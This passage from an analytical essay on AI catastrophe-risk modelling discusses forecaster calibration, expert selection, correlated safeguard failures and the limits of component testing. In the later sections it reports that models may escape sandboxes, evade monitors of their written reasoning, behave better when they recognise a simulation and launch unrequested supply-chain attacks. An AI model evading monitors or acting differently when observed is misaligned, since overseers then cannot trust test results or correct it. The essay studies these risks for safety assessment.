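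Later results also suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of progress. Most expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd himself forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and the best score was 94% by September. The comparison is informal and includes some of Todd's own forecasts, but most of the misses were underestimates.

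That does not justify multiplying every probability in a catastrophe network by a correction factor. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. A catastrophe, like a change in employment or output, is an effect of AI on the world. Forecasters who underestimate what AI systems can do may still judge correctly how slowly such effects follow, or may even overestimate the effects.

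### Choosing and scoring the experts

Modellers can test how well calibrated their experts are before using their estimates. They could ask each expert 20 questions about cyber attacks whose answers will be known within a year, and request a range for each answer that the expert is 90% sure contains the true value. Suitable questions are easy to find. The pass mark could be 16 ranges that contain the true value. A well calibrated expert would pass about 96% of the time, while an overconfident expert whose ranges contain the true value only half the time would pass less than 1% of the time.

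Passing would show that an expert understands short-term questions about cyber attacks, but it would be much weaker evidence of their judgement about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so the scores did not favour either the worried or the unworried forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that forecasters may be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions and poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers or superforecasters deserve more weight.

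The choice of experts can determine the answer. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. A modeller combining the two figures gets 10% with the arithmetic mean and 1.5% with the geometric mean. There is no outcome to show which method is better here.

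Experts' views also change quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. Modellers who use a table of expert estimates should therefore record the date of the estimates and ask the experts again before relying on the result.

A language model that replaces the experts has to fill the probability tables with conditional estimates, such as the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker has a certain AI system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The SaferAI modellers relied on a language model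 for eight of their nine networks, so they would need its score on conditional questions, not just its record on ordinary ones, to support those networks.

The baseline also has to use the same information the forecaster received. On ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasters, some questions come with the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026) calculated that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested had done better than they would have by copying that price. A language model that sees the experts' estimates before giving its own can also look accurate by staying close to them. Modellers should compare its score with the score it would get by repeating the figures it was shown.

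METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict the effects of AI conditional on several hypothetical test results (METR, 2025). These forecasts could be entered directly in a network's probability table. If one of the hypothetical results occurs, outsiders can start to score the forecasts that depended on it.

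### What component tests cannot reach

Even a network with well-tested intermediate nodes needs a probability for the final step to catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers find that an AI agent attempts a certain attack 15% of the time and that the safeguards miss 5% of attempts, while experts put the chance that a missed attack grows into a catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The probability of catastrophe is then between 0.075 and 75 in a million. Even if more testing made the 15% and the 5% exact, the estimate would still span a thousandfold range. If the legal limit is 1 in a million, the network cannot show whether the system meets it.

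As with the barriers at the gas liquefaction plant, testing safeguards separately does not show whether they tend to fail together. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the monitor misses half of the attacks that the filter misses, 5% do. Testing them together can reveal the difference. If the true rate is 5%, about 73 attempts would on average favour 5% over 1% by 20 to 1.

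But a joint test covers only the attacks that testers stage with the models they have. AISI warns that sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment, and monitoring could both become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Greater capability would then be a common cause of failure in safeguards that looked independent in tests with weaker models. OpenAI has found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when instructed to try. A network needs an arc from the model's capability to every safeguard that depends on the model being unable to do something.

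Missing pathways are the hardest gap to close. Specialists designed and reviewed Zero Energy, a small network, and the models still found routes through it that nobody had deliberately put there. A diagram of the whole world's computer systems is unlikely to include every route. AISI considers past incidents valuable for assessing models, but it describes detecting failures not seen in earlier models as an open technical question.

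### Whether bounds and precursors are enough

Defenders of component testing can answer that many decisions do not require the total probability of catastrophe. If every attack of a certain kind has to pass through one node, the probability of the whole attack cannot exceed the probability of that node. By the rule of three, 300 runs without an event put an upper bound of about 1% on the node's probability. Precursors, the smaller failures that come before a disaster, can justify action on their own. A 29.2% rate of unrequested attacks is a good reason to keep the classifiers on and add a sandbox, whatever the chance of catastrophe. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre did not need a catastrophe probability to tell organisations to take unmaintainable old systems offline and speed up their repairs.

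Reassuring results may still mislead. A bound from 300 clean runs applies only to the conditions of those runs, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave better in it than elsewhere. AISI has also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability, so a model that fails every attempt under a low limit may succeed under a higher one. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum for what the models can do, so an analyst cannot use them to set an upper bound on risk.

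Precursor counts can also fall while a serious risk rises. The total number of serious flags in the simulation that Socket describes fell by half from Sol to Astra, while AISI's figure for the rate of unrequested supply chain attacks rose nearly fivefold. Training can widen this gap between the count and the risk if a developer keeps adjusting a model until a known warning sign disappears from its tests. The developer may have removed the dangerous behaviour, or only the form of it that the tests detect.

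Each argument is right about a different decision. A developer who sees a precursor has a reason to add a safeguard, and if it proves unnecessary, the developer has usually lost some money or time. Removing a safeguard because no precursor appeared assumes that the test conditions were realistic, the list of pathways is complete and the remaining safeguards are independent. Component tests can therefore show that a network's estimate is too low, and sometimes that a system's risk is above the limit, long before they could show that it is below.
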